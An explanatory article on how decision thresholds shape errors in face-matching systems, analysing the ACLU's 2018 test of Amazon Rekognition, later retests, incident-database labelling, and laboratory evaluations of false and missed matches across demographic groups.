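# Misconfigured decision thresholds in deployed AI, with face matching as the main case

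## What a decision threshold does and what the failure label means

A decision threshold is the score at or above which a system's output counts as a "yes". Many AI systems need one because they produce scores rather than yes-or-no answers. A spam filter scores each email, and a face matcher scores each pair of faces. The threshold determines whether a score leads to an action, such as binning the email or telling a police officer that two photographs show the same man. The company that built the system or the customer who bought it may choose the threshold, and a customer who keeps the default setting has also made a choice. A badly chosen threshold can do harm even when nothing is wrong with the model.

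In the best-known dispute over a threshold, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face-matching service, Rekognition, at its default setting of 80% (Snow, 2018, *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). Amazon replied that police should use 99%. The case is recorded as *Incident 114* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI. One of the database's schemes for labelling technical causes includes the label "Misconfigured Threshold". Deciding whether such a label fits a given case takes some arithmetic.

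### From two photographs to a yes or no

*The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains how its Rekognition software matches faces. The software finds the face in a photograph, crops the image to the head and turns it upright. It then converts this image into a face vector, a list of numbers representing the face. Training makes the vectors more similar for photographs of the same person and less similar for photographs of different people.

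In a search, the probe is the face an operator is looking for, and the gallery is the set of stored faces, each held as a vector rather than a picture. The software compares the probe's vector with each vector in the gallery and returns a similarity score for each pair. It then applies the threshold, counting pairs that score at or above it as matches.

The system can make two kinds of error. In a false match, it declares two different people to be the same person. In a missed match, it fails to match two images of one person. Both happen because the scores for same-person and different-person pairs overlap. Same-person pairs mostly score high and different-person pairs mostly score low, but two photographs of one man taken fifteen years apart can score low, and sisters or lookalike strangers can score high.

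Raising the threshold from 80 to 90 changes the answer from "yes" to "no" for every pair that scored between 80 and 90. This removes the false matches in that range but also loses the true ones. Because no other answers change, a higher threshold never adds a false match or recovers a missed one, and a lower threshold has the opposite effect. Reducing both errors at once takes a better model or better photographs. The usual measure of false matches is the false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. Developers estimate it from test images whose identities they already know.

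Rekognition reports similarity scores as percentages, which readers can mistake for probabilities. AWS describes the score as a measure of how "likely" two faces are to belong to the same person, then correctly warns that even 99% similarity does not guarantee a match. The description is loose because a similarity score is a position on a scale that the vendor designed. A score of 99 means a 99% probability only if 99% of pairs with that score turn out to be the same person, and that share depends on who is being compared.

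Suppose, for illustration, that a score of 99 is 10,000 times as common among same-person pairs as among different-person pairs. If nine in ten people who present a badge at an office door own it, the odds of a true match start at nine to one, and a score of 99 raises them to 90,000 to one. In a large search, perhaps one comparison in a million involves the same person. The same score then raises the odds from one in a million to about one in a hundred, so the match is about 99% likely to be wrong.

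### What a mistake costs

Where should the threshold go? Decision theory has a standard answer, provided that a true probability is available. Let p be the probability that two images show the same person. Let C_false be the cost of acting on a false match, and C_missed the cost of passing over a true one. Treating the pair as a match carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Treating it as a non-match carries an expected cost of p × C_missed. Acting is the cheaper option when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

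p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. If a false match is 99 times as bad as a missed one, the cut-off is 0.99. If a missed match is worse, the cut-off is below 0.5, and it makes sense to act on some pairs that are probably not matches.

AWS's advice is broadly in line with this rule. It accepts a threshold of 80% for a personal photo collection, where a few wrong matches do little damage, and recommends 99% where accuracy matters. But AWS's figures are similarity scores, while the rule requires a calibrated probability, meaning one where 99 of every 100 pairs marked 0.99 really are the same person. A police chief who thinks a wrongful stop is 99 times as bad as a missed suspect gets 0.99 from the formula. Entering 99 in the settings would not apply that result, because a raw similarity score of 99 doesn't necessarily mean a 99% chance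 that two photos show the same person.

An agency could close the gap by taking a large sample of pairs from its own kind of search, establishing which ones truly match, and finding the score at which the probability of a match reaches the required level. That score would hold only for that version of the product and that kind of photograph, and only while genuine matches stayed about as common as they were in the sample, for the reason the office door example illustrates.

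How much harm an error does is also debatable. AWS holds that police should use face matching only to narrow the list of candidates, with a person examining the results. A low threshold is quite reasonable if that reviewer reliably rejects wrong candidates, because a false match then takes up only a few minutes of staff time. If the reviewer tends to go along with the software, the harm falls on the person the police visit. The case for a low threshold in police work therefore depends on the quality of the review. The agency choosing the threshold is also seldom the one harmed by a false match.

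### Large galleries and rare targets

Even a well-chosen threshold can stop being suitable when the search around it changes. The size of the gallery is the plainest example. Suppose the person in the probe image is not in the gallery at all, so that any match is a false one. Write f for the false match rate and N for the number of faces in the gallery. The chance that one comparison goes right is 1 − f, the chance that all N go right is (1 − f)^N, and the chance of at least one false match is:

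1 − (1 − f)^N

If the false match rate f were, hypothetically, one in a million, searching a gallery of 25,000 faces, the size of the one the ACLU built, would have about a 2.5% chance of producing at least one false match. With the same model and threshold, the chance for a gallery of one million would be about 63%. Reducing that to 2.5% would require a false match rate of about one in 40 million, which means a higher threshold and more missed matches.

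The formula treats comparisons as independent, but real ones are not. Some faces resemble many others, and a gallery may hold several photographs of the same lookalike, so false matches tend to cluster on certain probes. For the same average error rate, clustering makes the chance of at least one false match lower than the formula gives, but the expected number of false matches is still f × N.

AWS calls the number of misidentifications a customer can tolerate "a direct result of the threshold setting". The threshold does determine the number of false matches if the model and gallery are fixed and the supply of similar photographs is steady. But if the gallery grows fortyfold, the customer will get more false matches at the same threshold.

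A second difficulty, which often confuses public argument, is that when targets are rare, many alerts can be wrong even if the system seldom flags the wrong person. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 people walk past a police camera and 10 of them are on a watchlist. The system catches 9 of the 10. Of the other 9,990 people, one in 1,000 triggers an alert, which makes about 10 false alerts. Officers therefore receive about 19 alerts, of which about 10 are wrong.

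This system raises a false alert for 0.1% of the people it scans who are not on the list, and about 53% of its alerts are false. Both figures describe the same afternoon and use the same count of false alerts, but the first divides that count by everyone in that group, and the second divides it by everyone the system flagged. A police force that wants to reassure the public will naturally quote the first figure, but the second is more useful to a person whom officers have just stopped.

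The second figure also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. If only one had walked past, with the same nine-in-ten chance of being caught, about 92% of the alerts would have been wrong, with no change to the software or the threshold. A higher threshold can improve the figure, but the system may then miss more wanted people. Suppose it cut false alerts to one in 10,000 people but caught only 7 of the 10 wanted people. Officers would receive about 8 alerts, one of them wrong, and the system would miss three wanted people instead of one.

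Both of these rates differ from the false match rate defined earlier. The system compares each face that passes the camera with every face on the watchlist, so one scan contains many comparisons, and the gallery-size formula applies within that scan. A figure such as "one in 1,000" means little unless its author states whether the 1,000 are comparisons, scans or something else.

### The "Misconfigured Threshold" label

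The label belongs to the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy. Pittaras and McGregor presented it at a workshop in February 2023, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, as a way to infer technical causes from public accounts of AI incidents. The taxonomy records what the system was for, such as face recognition; how its makers built it, such as with a particular kind of neural network; and the technical reasons it failed, such as a misconfigured threshold.

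Annotators attach a confidence marker to each label. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, a "known" failure cause is one that "almost certainly" contributed to the failure, and a "potential" one "probably" did. Annotators can also attach the supporting passage from the report and a comment explaining their reasoning.

The markers matter because most of the evidence is press coverage, and journalists seldom report technical settings. The procedure that Pittaras and McGregor propose makes up for this with inference. An annotator reads the system's goal from the report, looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, and uses those and expert knowledge to infer the likely methods and then the likely causes. This is a sensible way to work with poor evidence, but a doubtful diagnosis in an early face-matching case can become a precedent for later ones.

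In the first trial, expert annotators labelled 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time. They marked slightly more than half of their labels as "potential" and assigned an average of 3.78 failure causes to each incident. An incident can have several GMF labels at once, such as one for a threshold and another for biased data.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), which Pittaras and McGregor co-wrote, lists a system's configuration among the facts that outsiders often cannot learn. A threshold is part of that configuration, so it is among the causes that a newspaper reader is least able to confirm unless somebody involved discloses the setting.

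Coverage is also thin. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted GMF labels on 188 of more than 750 incidents. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) reports 1,366 incidents as of March 2026 and describes the taxonomy labels as optional, inconsistently filled in and underused. Four months later, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) noted that no taxonomy covers the full database. If editors had added no GMF labels since 2024, the 188 would be about 14% of the March 2026 total. They may have added some, but the labels are still too incomplete to estimate how common bad thresholds are.

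The label "Misconfigured Threshold" most naturally means that somebody set a cut-off wrongly for the use at hand. Pittaras and McGregor's design calls for a description of up to 30 words for every label, but the database's GMF page does not print the one for this label, so the official wording is unconfirmed. The page does not give the label's incident count either. It lists five failure causes under "known", from "Generalization Failure" with 68 incidents down to "Misinformation Generation Hazard" with 36, and five under "potential", ending with "Underfitting" at 15. "Misconfigured Threshold" is in neither list. If these are the five most common causes in each field, as the descending order suggests, the label has at most 36 "known" incidents and at most 15 "potential" ones, and possibly far fewer.

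The entry for the ACLU test is also inconclusive. It lists GMF among the taxonomies that editors have applied but doesn't display the GMF labels, so whether they include "Misconfigured Threshold" is unconfirmed. The labels it does display come from two other taxonomies and concern unequal treatment. One is a taxonomy of harms from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and a note under it refers to Rekognition's "disproportionate inaccuracy on the faces of people of color". The other is a list of AI risks compiled at MIT, from which a machine assigned the label "Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation" in a 2024 copy of the entry. The AI Incident Database's *Incidente 114*, the Spanish version of the entry, shows that this label had changed to "Unequal performance across groups" by 2026.

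The entry rests on a single document, the ACLU's own post, stored as *Report 1439* in the AI Incident Database. The post mentions "the default match settings" but gives no number. An annotator would need other sources to learn that the setting was 80% and that Amazon thought it was wrong for police use, and so to diagnose a threshold problem.

### Telling a bad threshold from other faults

AWS quotes Matt Wood of Amazon, who compared a badly set threshold to a wrong oven temperature and said nobody should throw away an oven because someone burned the pizza. The comparison is a good one, but it applies only if some threshold works for the task, as some temperature bakes the pizza.

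A weak model fails that test. If the scores of same-person and different-person pairs overlap heavily, every threshold produces too many errors of one kind or the other, and moving it only changes who suffers from them. When training data is biased, a model that has learned from few faces of some group may give high scores to pairs of different people in that group, so a single threshold produces more false matches for them than for others. Raising the threshold reduces false matches for everyone but may still leave the gap between groups. A bad input image makes the score unreliable before any threshold applies. If developers tested a threshold on clear portraits and an operator uses it on a blurred still from a security camera, nobody has measured the error rates for that use, and the remedy is often to reject the image.

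These faults can occur together, and one can be mistaken for another, because a high enough threshold would have prevented any single false match. For the same reason, saying after a false match that "the threshold was too low" explains almost nothing. The diagnosis is justified only if the same system, with the same kind of images, would have made acceptably few false matches and missed matches at another threshold. Showing this requires error rates from many comparisons, including the missed matches, which don't make the news.

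The same problem arises outside face matching. The database's GMF page lists no incidents under the label, so other cases can illustrate the kind of error but not how the label is actually used. Paeth and colleagues cite an incident in which Tesla's Autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. The cause could have been a threshold set too low or a model that had seen too few low moons in training. A separate catalogue, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), includes a more serious case, *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* (2025). A gun detector at Kenwood High School in Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a firearm, and police handcuffed and searched the student, Taki Allen. A higher threshold might well have prevented the alert, but it might also have made the detector miss real guns. The OECD's summary gives neither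 the score nor the threshold.

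## Outside tests of Amazon Rekognition

### The ACLU test of July 2018

The ACLU's Northern California branch ran its test on the version of Rekognition that Amazon offers to the public. The testers loaded 25,000 arrest photos into a gallery, left the match setting at its default of 80%, and searched the gallery using public photos of every member of Congress. The test cost $12.33, according to Snow, a lawyer at the branch. Rekognition matched 28 of the 535 members to someone else's arrest photo, including three senators and 25 representatives, one of whom was the civil rights leader John Lewis. The ACLU of Northern California said that an independent expert had verified the results and that the setup mirrored an Oregon sheriff's department's use of the software.

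Rekognition falsely matched 28 of 535 members, or 5.2% of searches. Each search compared one portrait with 25,000 faces, so the test involved about 13.4 million comparisons and produced roughly 2 false matches per million. (The ACLU counted members rather than matches, so this rate is slightly higher if anyone matched two mugshots.) The gallery-size formula shows how such a low error rate per comparison still led to a false match in about one search out of 19.

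Amazon encouraged people to read similarity scores as probabilities. In a statement published in Inverse's *Amazon Responds to ACLU's Highly Critical Report of Its Rekognition Software*, the company described the confidence threshold as "the percentage likelihood that Rekognition found a match". Yet all 28 of these matches were wrong, despite scoring at least 80.

### The racial disparity

Nearly 40% of the 28 false matches, or about 11, were of people of color, who made up about 20% of Congress. If each false match had a 20% chance of falling on a member of color, the expected number would be 5.6, and the probability of getting 11 or more by chance would be about 0.015 (the sum of C(28, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(28 − k) for k from 11 to 28). The published list of names seems to contain 12 members of color, six from the Congressional Black Caucus and six Latino members. The probability of 12 or more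 is about 0.005.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the count is so small that a few matches could change the result. If three of the 11 false matches had fallen on white members instead, the probability would have been about 0.18, too high to support much of a conclusion.

A more serious problem is that the ACLU did not publish the racial make-up of its gallery. False matches occur between people who look alike, so if the arrest photos included a large share of Black and Latino faces, members of color would have had more potential lookalikes and drawn more false matches, even from a model that was equally accurate for everyone. The disparity would then have come at least partly from the gallery, and the test cannot separate that effect from bias in the model. Real mugshot galleries may be just as lopsided, so people of color could face the same disparity in actual searches.

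Some coverage made the disparity look larger than it was. Gizmodo reported an error rate of 39% for non-white members, but 39% was their share of the false matches. If non-white members held about 107 of the 535 seats, their 11 false matches give an error rate of about 10%, compared with about 4% for white members.

### Amazon's reply

Amazon first responded on the day the ACLU published. A spokesperson said that an 80% threshold was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" and other social media uses but not for identifying individuals, and that Amazon guided police customers to set at least 95% (Route Fifty, *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems*). The next day Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at AWS, raised the figure to at least 99% for law enforcement matches, writing that "we continue to recommend" that level (Wood, 2018, *Amazon recommends 99%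 or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*).

The hot dog example is a weak defence of the 80% default, because that setting is for Rekognition's face search, which looks only for faces. Wood conceded that 80% works badly on faces, and GeekWire quotes the post as calling it "far too low to ensure the accurate identification of individuals".

Wood also reported that Amazon had rerun the test at a threshold of 99%, comparing photos of members of Congress with a gallery of 850,000 faces, 34 times the size of the ACLU's. Amazon found no misidentifications. This is impressive evidence about false matches, because at the ACLU's rate of about 2 per million comparisons, 535 searches of a gallery that large would have produced around 950 of them.

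That estimate assumes that Amazon's gallery contained lookalikes about as often as the ACLU's did. But Wood argued that the ACLU's choice of faces might itself have skewed the results, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology*. Biometric Update objected that Amazon offered no assurance that its customers would avoid the same mistake. Wood's argument also weakens Amazon's rerun, because Amazon changed the gallery and the threshold together. Comparing its result with the ACLU's therefore cannot show how much each change contributed, whereas searching one gallery at both 80% and 99% would show the threshold's effect.

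A test with zero errors also does not establish that the error rate is zero. If the true chance of a false match in one search is p, the chance of seeing none in n searches is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly set the upper limit for p at the value that gives a 5% chance of seeing no errors. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. If Amazon searched for all 535 members, the true rate could be as high as 3/535, or about 0.56%, which is about one false match in every 180 searches. That is still far lower than one in 19, but a police force that runs thousands of searches a year could not treat it as zero.

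The larger omission from Wood's reported results is the number of missed matches. A system that never declares a match will also make no false ones. To show that 99% was a good setting, Amazon needed to add other photographs of the same politicians to the gallery and count how many of them the software found. Nasir Memon, a computer scientist at New York University, told Route Fifty that if the threshold was high, someone could evade the system by changing their appearance a little.

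The ACLU did not measure missed matches either. It did not answer Route Fifty's questions about whether it planned to retest at a higher threshold and examine missed matches.

### People who check the results

Wood also argued that police use Rekognition "almost exclusively" to narrow the field, after which people review the candidates. The ACLU's test had no human reviewer, so it measured only what the software would show an officer. The number of innocent people police would then question could be much lower.

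This defence is in tension with the demand for a 99% threshold, because reliable review makes a low threshold tolerable. Patrick Grother, who ran face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gave Route Fifty an example. After the 2018 shooting at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper in Maryland, the suspect would not give a name, so officials searched the state's database with a photo. Grother said that in such a case investigators can set the threshold at practically zero and work through a ranked list of candidates, because they have the time. A high threshold is necessary when there are too many searches for the staff to check.

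Grother nonetheless thought nobody would call the threshold in the ACLU's test appropriate. The two views are consistent, because no investigators screened the matches in that test. Amazon recommended both a 99% threshold and human review, a cautious combination, but the rerun tested only the threshold.

Amazon reported a second test with no false matches in January 2019, after researchers at the MIT Media Lab found that Rekognition was worse at classifying the gender of women and people with darker skin. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Wood objected that classifying a face and matching it to another are different functions. He was right, so the MIT study has no direct bearing on the match threshold. Wood added that Amazon had compared photos from parliamentary websites with MegaFace, a dataset of 1 million images, and found "exactly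 zero" false matches at 99%. The post did not give the number of searches, so readers cannot apply the rule of three, and it again gave no figure for missed matches.

### The ACLU's answer

The ACLU did not dispute that a higher threshold would have produced fewer false matches. It replied, in a response the ACLU of Northern California published on the day of the test, that Amazon had chosen the setting. Users did not have to state their purpose, and the default was 80% for everyone. Amazon's own website also showed 80% in an illustration of "Face-Based User Verification", which means confirming people's identities from their faces. This example damages Amazon's position more than the default does, because it applies 80% to identifying individuals, a use for which the spokesperson had called that threshold inappropriate.

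A second statement, the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test*, cited a June 2017 blog post by Amazon and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, on how to find people in arrest photos with Rekognition, which set the threshold at 85%. It also noted that Amazon's recommended threshold rose from 95% to 99% within two days of the ACLU's test. Strictly, "at least 95%" does not contradict 99%. But a police department that followed Amazon's published example would have used a threshold much closer to the ACLU's than to Wood's.

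### Comparitech's repeat in 2020

Almost two years later Comparitech, a website that reviews privacy and security products, repeated the test and added British politicians. The ACLU had not published its data, so Comparitech drew four random sets of 25,000 arrest photos and searched each for every politician. Comparitech's *Amazon face recognition falsely matches 105 US and UK politicians* reports that at a threshold of 80% Rekognition falsely matched an average of 32 of 530 US politicians and 73 of 1,429 British ones per set, and that at 95% it falsely matched none.

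The US rate was 6% (32 of 530), not the 13% Comparitech gives. The rate for British politicians was 5%, so there is hardly a gap to explain by suggesting, as Comparitech does, that they might look substantially different to the software. The rise from 28 false matches in 2018 to 32 is well within what chance would produce, particularly with different arrest photos, so it doesn't support Comparitech's conclusion that Rekognition had done worse. It is fairer to say that the ACLU's result held up, since both tests found about 2 false matches per million comparisons at the 80% threshold.

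The repeat is more useful for evaluating thresholds above 80%, because it applied several thresholds to the same searches. Twelve politicians had false matches scoring 90 or higher, and none had one scoring 95 or higher. The 85% threshold in Amazon's 2017 example would therefore have allowed false matches for at least those twelve, while the spokesperson's 95% would have excluded every false match in the experiment. Given no false matches at 95% among 1,959 politicians, the rule of three puts the highest plausible false match rate at that threshold at about 0.15% of searches against a gallery of 25,000.

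Six of the twelve were not white. Congress is about one-fifth non-white, so even if all twelve had come from there, the chance of six or more would be only about 2%. Any from the UK Parliament would make the chance lower, because Comparitech puts the non-white share there at about one-tenth. The disparity appeared again among the highest-scoring errors, but the make-up of the arrest photos is unknown, so the same doubt about its cause remains.

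Comparitech acknowledged that it could not measure missed matches because its galleries contained no second photographs of the politicians. It also noted that portraits and mugshots both show a clear face looking at the camera. Finding no false matches at a 95% threshold on such images is weak evidence of how the system would perform on stills from a street camera.

### Amazon's advice since 2018

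Amazon did not consistently recommend 99% even after Wood's post. *About-Face*, a timeline by the US watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, records that Amazon defended a police customer's use of Rekognition with no minimum score after journalists reported it in early 2019. A spokesman spoke approvingly of police who were "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads". Amazon soon returned to 99% in proposed rules for governments, which also called for human review of police matches, according to ITPro's *Amazon outlines regulatory framework for facial recognition*.

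In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, Amazon stopped police use of Rekognition for a year, hoping Congress would use the time to legislate, according to ITPro's *Amazon halts police use of its facial recognition tech*. In May 2021, it extended the moratorium until further notice, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021).

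The moratorium was still in the AWS service terms of May 2026, but it is narrow. It bars police departments from using face comparison in criminal investigations, except to find missing persons. The terms also set conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that use it in such investigations, which suggests that Amazon still permits this for agencies other than police departments. When the US Department of Justice disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition, Amazon told Computer Weekly that the disclosure was not evidence of a breach, since the product has many functions unrelated to faces. A former employee has alleged in a lawsuit that Amazon broke the moratorium, which Amazon denies. Biometric Update had not verified the documents in the case when it reported the denial.

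For law enforcement agencies, the terms require a trained person to examine the evidence independently before taking any action that could affect someone's civil liberties. The terms don't specify a threshold. AWS still recommends 99% on its public information page, but an agency could ignore that recommendation without breaking these terms.

AWS's *SearchFacesByImage*, the current documentation for searching a gallery, still gives the default threshold as 80%. The default for comparing two images is also 80%, but five of the seven code samples in AWS's *Comparing faces in images* set the threshold at 70%. Developers often start by copying samples, so 70% may be the first setting many of them run. The guide recommends human review for any decision that affects a person's rights.

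Amazon has raised the example threshold it gives for identity checks. Its website used 80% in 2018, while AWS's October 2024 guide to the responsible use of face matching suggests 95%, with 80% as an example for finding people in photos and films. The public information page suggests 99% for checking a face against an employee badge. AWS also tells customers in the guide to find their own threshold by testing on labelled pairs of representative images, which is better than adopting any of these numbers.

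### Who set the threshold wrongly?

The ACLU was testing what a customer gets without changing any settings, not running a police search, so the default threshold was the right one to use, although Amazon blamed the ACLU for the result. But the ACLU should also have run the test at 95% or 99%, which would have cost about another $12 and shown how much of the problem the threshold explained. Without that second run, the headline result supports a claim about Rekognition as Amazon shipped it, but only a much weaker claim about Rekognition as a careful police force would use it.

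Grother's view is that the end user must always set the threshold appropriately. This is reasonable for an agency that knows its own photographs, its gallery and its reviewers. It is less reasonable for a sheriff's office in early 2018 that had a default of 80%, a published police example at 85% and no prompt to state how it was using the software. Once Amazon had publicly recommended 99%, a department that left the setting at 80% without planning for review had much less excuse.

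Amazon bears most of the responsibility for the 2018 setting. It chose the default, marketed the product to police, and then said that the default was unfit for identifying people. In its defence, no single threshold suits both family photo apps and murder inquiries, and a default of 99% would have made the apps miss many relatives. But Amazon did not need a universal default. It could have required every customer to enter a threshold, or enforced a minimum for police accounts. Rekognition already enforces a minimum for streaming video, where, according to AWS's *FaceSearchSettings*, it raises any threshold below 80 to 80.

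These tests do not establish whether 99% was the right correction. Comparitech found no false matches on clear portraits from 95% upward, so raising the threshold to 99% may have prevented few false matches on such images while losing some true ones. The higher threshold may be worthwhile for a gallery of millions. Choosing between 95% and 99% requires a count of the true matches lost at each, which none of the ACLU, Comparitech or Amazon's reported reruns provided.

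## Laboratory evaluations of face matching at different thresholds

Laboratories have published counts of false and missed matches at several thresholds for a few products. A customer can produce its own counts if it has enough photographs of people whose identities it knows.

### Setting a threshold from test data

The tester starts with same-person pairs that resemble those in the planned use. If officers will use stills from shop cameras to search arrest photos, each pair should contain one still and one arrest photo. The tester then re-pairs the same photographs to make different-person pairs. With 3,000 people and two photographs of each, pairing each person's first photograph with everyone else's second gives about 9 million different-person pairs.

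The software then scores every pair. For each threshold, the tester calculates the share of same-person pairs that score below it and the share of different-person pairs that score at or above it, and plots both shares against the threshold. As the threshold increases, the first curve rises and the second falls.

An agency with 25,000 stored faces that accepts a false match in one of every 100 searches needs a false match rate of about one in 2.5 million comparisons, according to the gallery-size formula. It should use the lowest threshold that achieves this rate, because higher thresholds miss more true matches. It can read how many it will still miss from the missed-match curve.

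An average error rate can hide a much higher rate in one demographic group, so the tester repeats the count for each group at the chosen threshold. AWS also recommends retesting periodically in case the images or its service have changed.

AWS's *Metrics for evaluating an identity verification solution* works through an example with Rekognition, using 204 same-person pairs and 1,020 different-person pairs. At a threshold of 80 the software missed 22 true matches and made one false match. At 90 it missed 35 and made no false matches. At 99 it missed 99, almost half, so going from 90 to 99 lost 64 true matches and prevented no false ones. (AWS's table gives the missed-match rate at 99 as 0.5%, but 99 out of 204 is 49%.)

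The AWS example is only a demonstration, so it is weak evidence against a threshold of 99. AWS does not describe the photographs, and one same-person pair scored 0.28 out of 100, which suggests a very poor image or a labelling mistake. The sample is also far too small to measure false matches. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 1,020 comparisons is compatible with a false match rate of 0.3%, or about 73 false matches per search of 25,000 faces. Establishing a rate of one in 2.5 million would take at least 7.5 million different-person pairs without an error. The 3,000 people above could supply that many, although pairs that reuse the same faces are less informative than independent ones.

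### iBeta's test of Rekognition at 95

iBeta, an accredited testing laboratory, evaluated Rekognition at a threshold of 95 on six groups divided by skin tone and gender. According to AWS, the software correctly rejected at least 99.99988% of different-person pairs in every group and recognised at least 99.97185% of same-person pairs. The worst group therefore had 1.2 false matches per million comparisons, and at most about one true match in 3,550 went missing.

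At a false match rate of 1.2 per million, a search of 25,000 faces has about a 3% chance of producing at least one false match, and a search of one million has about a 70% chance. These estimates assume that comparisons are independent and that a search works like a series of one-to-one comparisons. Patrick Grother of NIST pointed out in Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* that some developers do not build search that way. The estimates also assume that every face in the gallery is as easily confused with the probe as the faces in iBeta's worst group were with one another.

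That last assumption is probably too pessimistic. Comparitech made about 49 million comparisons per gallery in 2020, so at iBeta's worst-group rate it should have found around 59 false matches at a threshold of 95, but it found none. The person in a random arrest photo usually differs from a politician in age, sex or race, which makes a false match less likely.

However, the iBeta result probably understates how often the software would miss true matches in police work. The test used high-quality images, with good lighting, no blur and nothing covering the face. In AWS's demonstration, the same product at the same threshold missed 51 of 204 true matches, or 25%, while iBeta's highest miss rate was 0.03%. The software versions may have differed, but a gap that large shows that a threshold is a poor guide to error rates unless the type of photograph is also specified.

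### The National Physical Laboratory's tests

The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has tested three products used by British police on the same people. In summer 2022, about 400 recruits, mostly hired extras with some police cadets, walked past police cameras about 4,000 times in total at five real deployments in London and Cardiff. They also posed for still photographs. NPL compared the video and stills with a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and white men and women. NPL made the gallery at least ten times the size of a normal watchlist so that there would be enough errors to compare groups.

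Mansfield's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023) covers NEC's NeoFace V4, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers Cognitec's software for the Police National Database, and the laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers the product that Essex Police chose. The percentages below are shares of walk-throughs or searches, not of individual comparisons.

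| Software and images | Threshold | Correct matches, person in gallery | False matches, person not in gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC, live video | 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% |
| NEC, live video | 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% |
| NEC, live video | 0.64 | 79% | 0% |
| Cognitec, stills | 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| Cognitec, stills | 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| Cognitec, stills | 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% |
| Corsight, live video | 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% |
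| Corsight, live video | 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% |
| Corsight, live video | 63 | 83.1% | 0% |

NEC's NeoFace has a default threshold of 0.6. When Mansfield loosened the settings for detecting faces, correct matches at 0.6 rose to 89% and false matches rose to 0.30%, so the threshold is not the only setting that affects both missed and false matches. With a watchlist of 10,000, about one in 6,000 passers-by would trigger a false alert.

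At a threshold of 0.56, the software falsely matched 33 recruits, of whom 22 were Black, eight Asian and three white, although white recruits made 45% of the walk-throughs and Black recruits 29%. Mansfield found the racial difference in false matches statistically significant at 0.56 but not at 0.6, and recommended that police use 0.6 or above where possible.

The finding of "no significant difference" does not mean that the error rates were equal. At 0.6, with the looser settings, the software falsely matched only seven recruits, four Asian and three Black. If every group had faced the same risk, the chance of no white recruits among the seven would have been about 1.5% (0.55^7). Choosing that comparison after seeing the result exaggerates its strength, but the imbalance fits the pattern at lower thresholds. Mansfield's estimates from still photographs also show a gap at 0.6, with a false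 match rate for a typical Metropolitan Police watchlist of about one in 4,700 for Black women and below one in 10,000 for white women. The better argument for 0.6 is that it makes false alerts so rare that any gap affects few people.

The still photographs also show why a ranked candidate list can succeed where a threshold fails. NeoFace ranked the right person first in every search. But the highest score between two different people, excluding a pair of identical twins, was 0.653, and the true match scored lower than that in 13 of about 4,000 searches, so no threshold could have separated all the true matches from the false ones.

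**The Police National Database.** NPL ran 3,513 searches with the right person in the gallery and 3,914 without. At a threshold of 0.8, searches for Black women who were not in the gallery produced a false match 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for white women. The ratio of almost 100 is uncertain, because 0.1% of roughly 800 searches for white women is about one error, and a second error would have halved the ratio. The disparity itself is clear. At 0.75 the rates were 38.5% and 3.2%, a ratio of 12, and at 0.7 they were 71.6% and 14.9%, a ratio of five. A smaller ratio is not necessarily an improvement, because lowering the threshold reduced the ratio but greatly increased false matches for both groups.

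At a threshold of 0.9 the false matches disappeared, but a different disparity appeared. The software found 98% of the Asian people who were in the gallery, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. At 0.8 it had found about 99% of each group. Police faced this trade-off when they raised the database's threshold and then lowered it again.

These errors put at risk the people whose custody photographs are in the database, since they may become suspects. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe image. To estimate the effect in practice, NPL reweighted its searches to match the ethnicity and gender of people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 9% of the top-ranked false candidates but only 1% of arrests in NPL's figures.

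With Corsight set to a threshold of 55, NPL counted seven false alerts involving three recruits, too few to compare groups. At 50, there were 21 false alerts involving ten recruits, none of them white, and the differences between groups were significant. Black women had the highest false alert rate, at 2.67% of walk-throughs.

Whether a threshold of 50 is acceptable depends on the size of the watchlist. The College of Policing, which issues professional guidance to police in England and Wales, suggests a false alert rate below one in 1,000. Based on NPL's figures, the rate for Black women would be about one in 375 with 18,000 faces on the watchlist, and about one in 3,700 with 1,800. NPL therefore judged the threshold inequitable for the larger list but equitable for the smaller one. It also found that raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halved false alerts. If that pattern held,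 a watchlist ten times as long would need a threshold about 12 points higher to keep the false alert rate the same.

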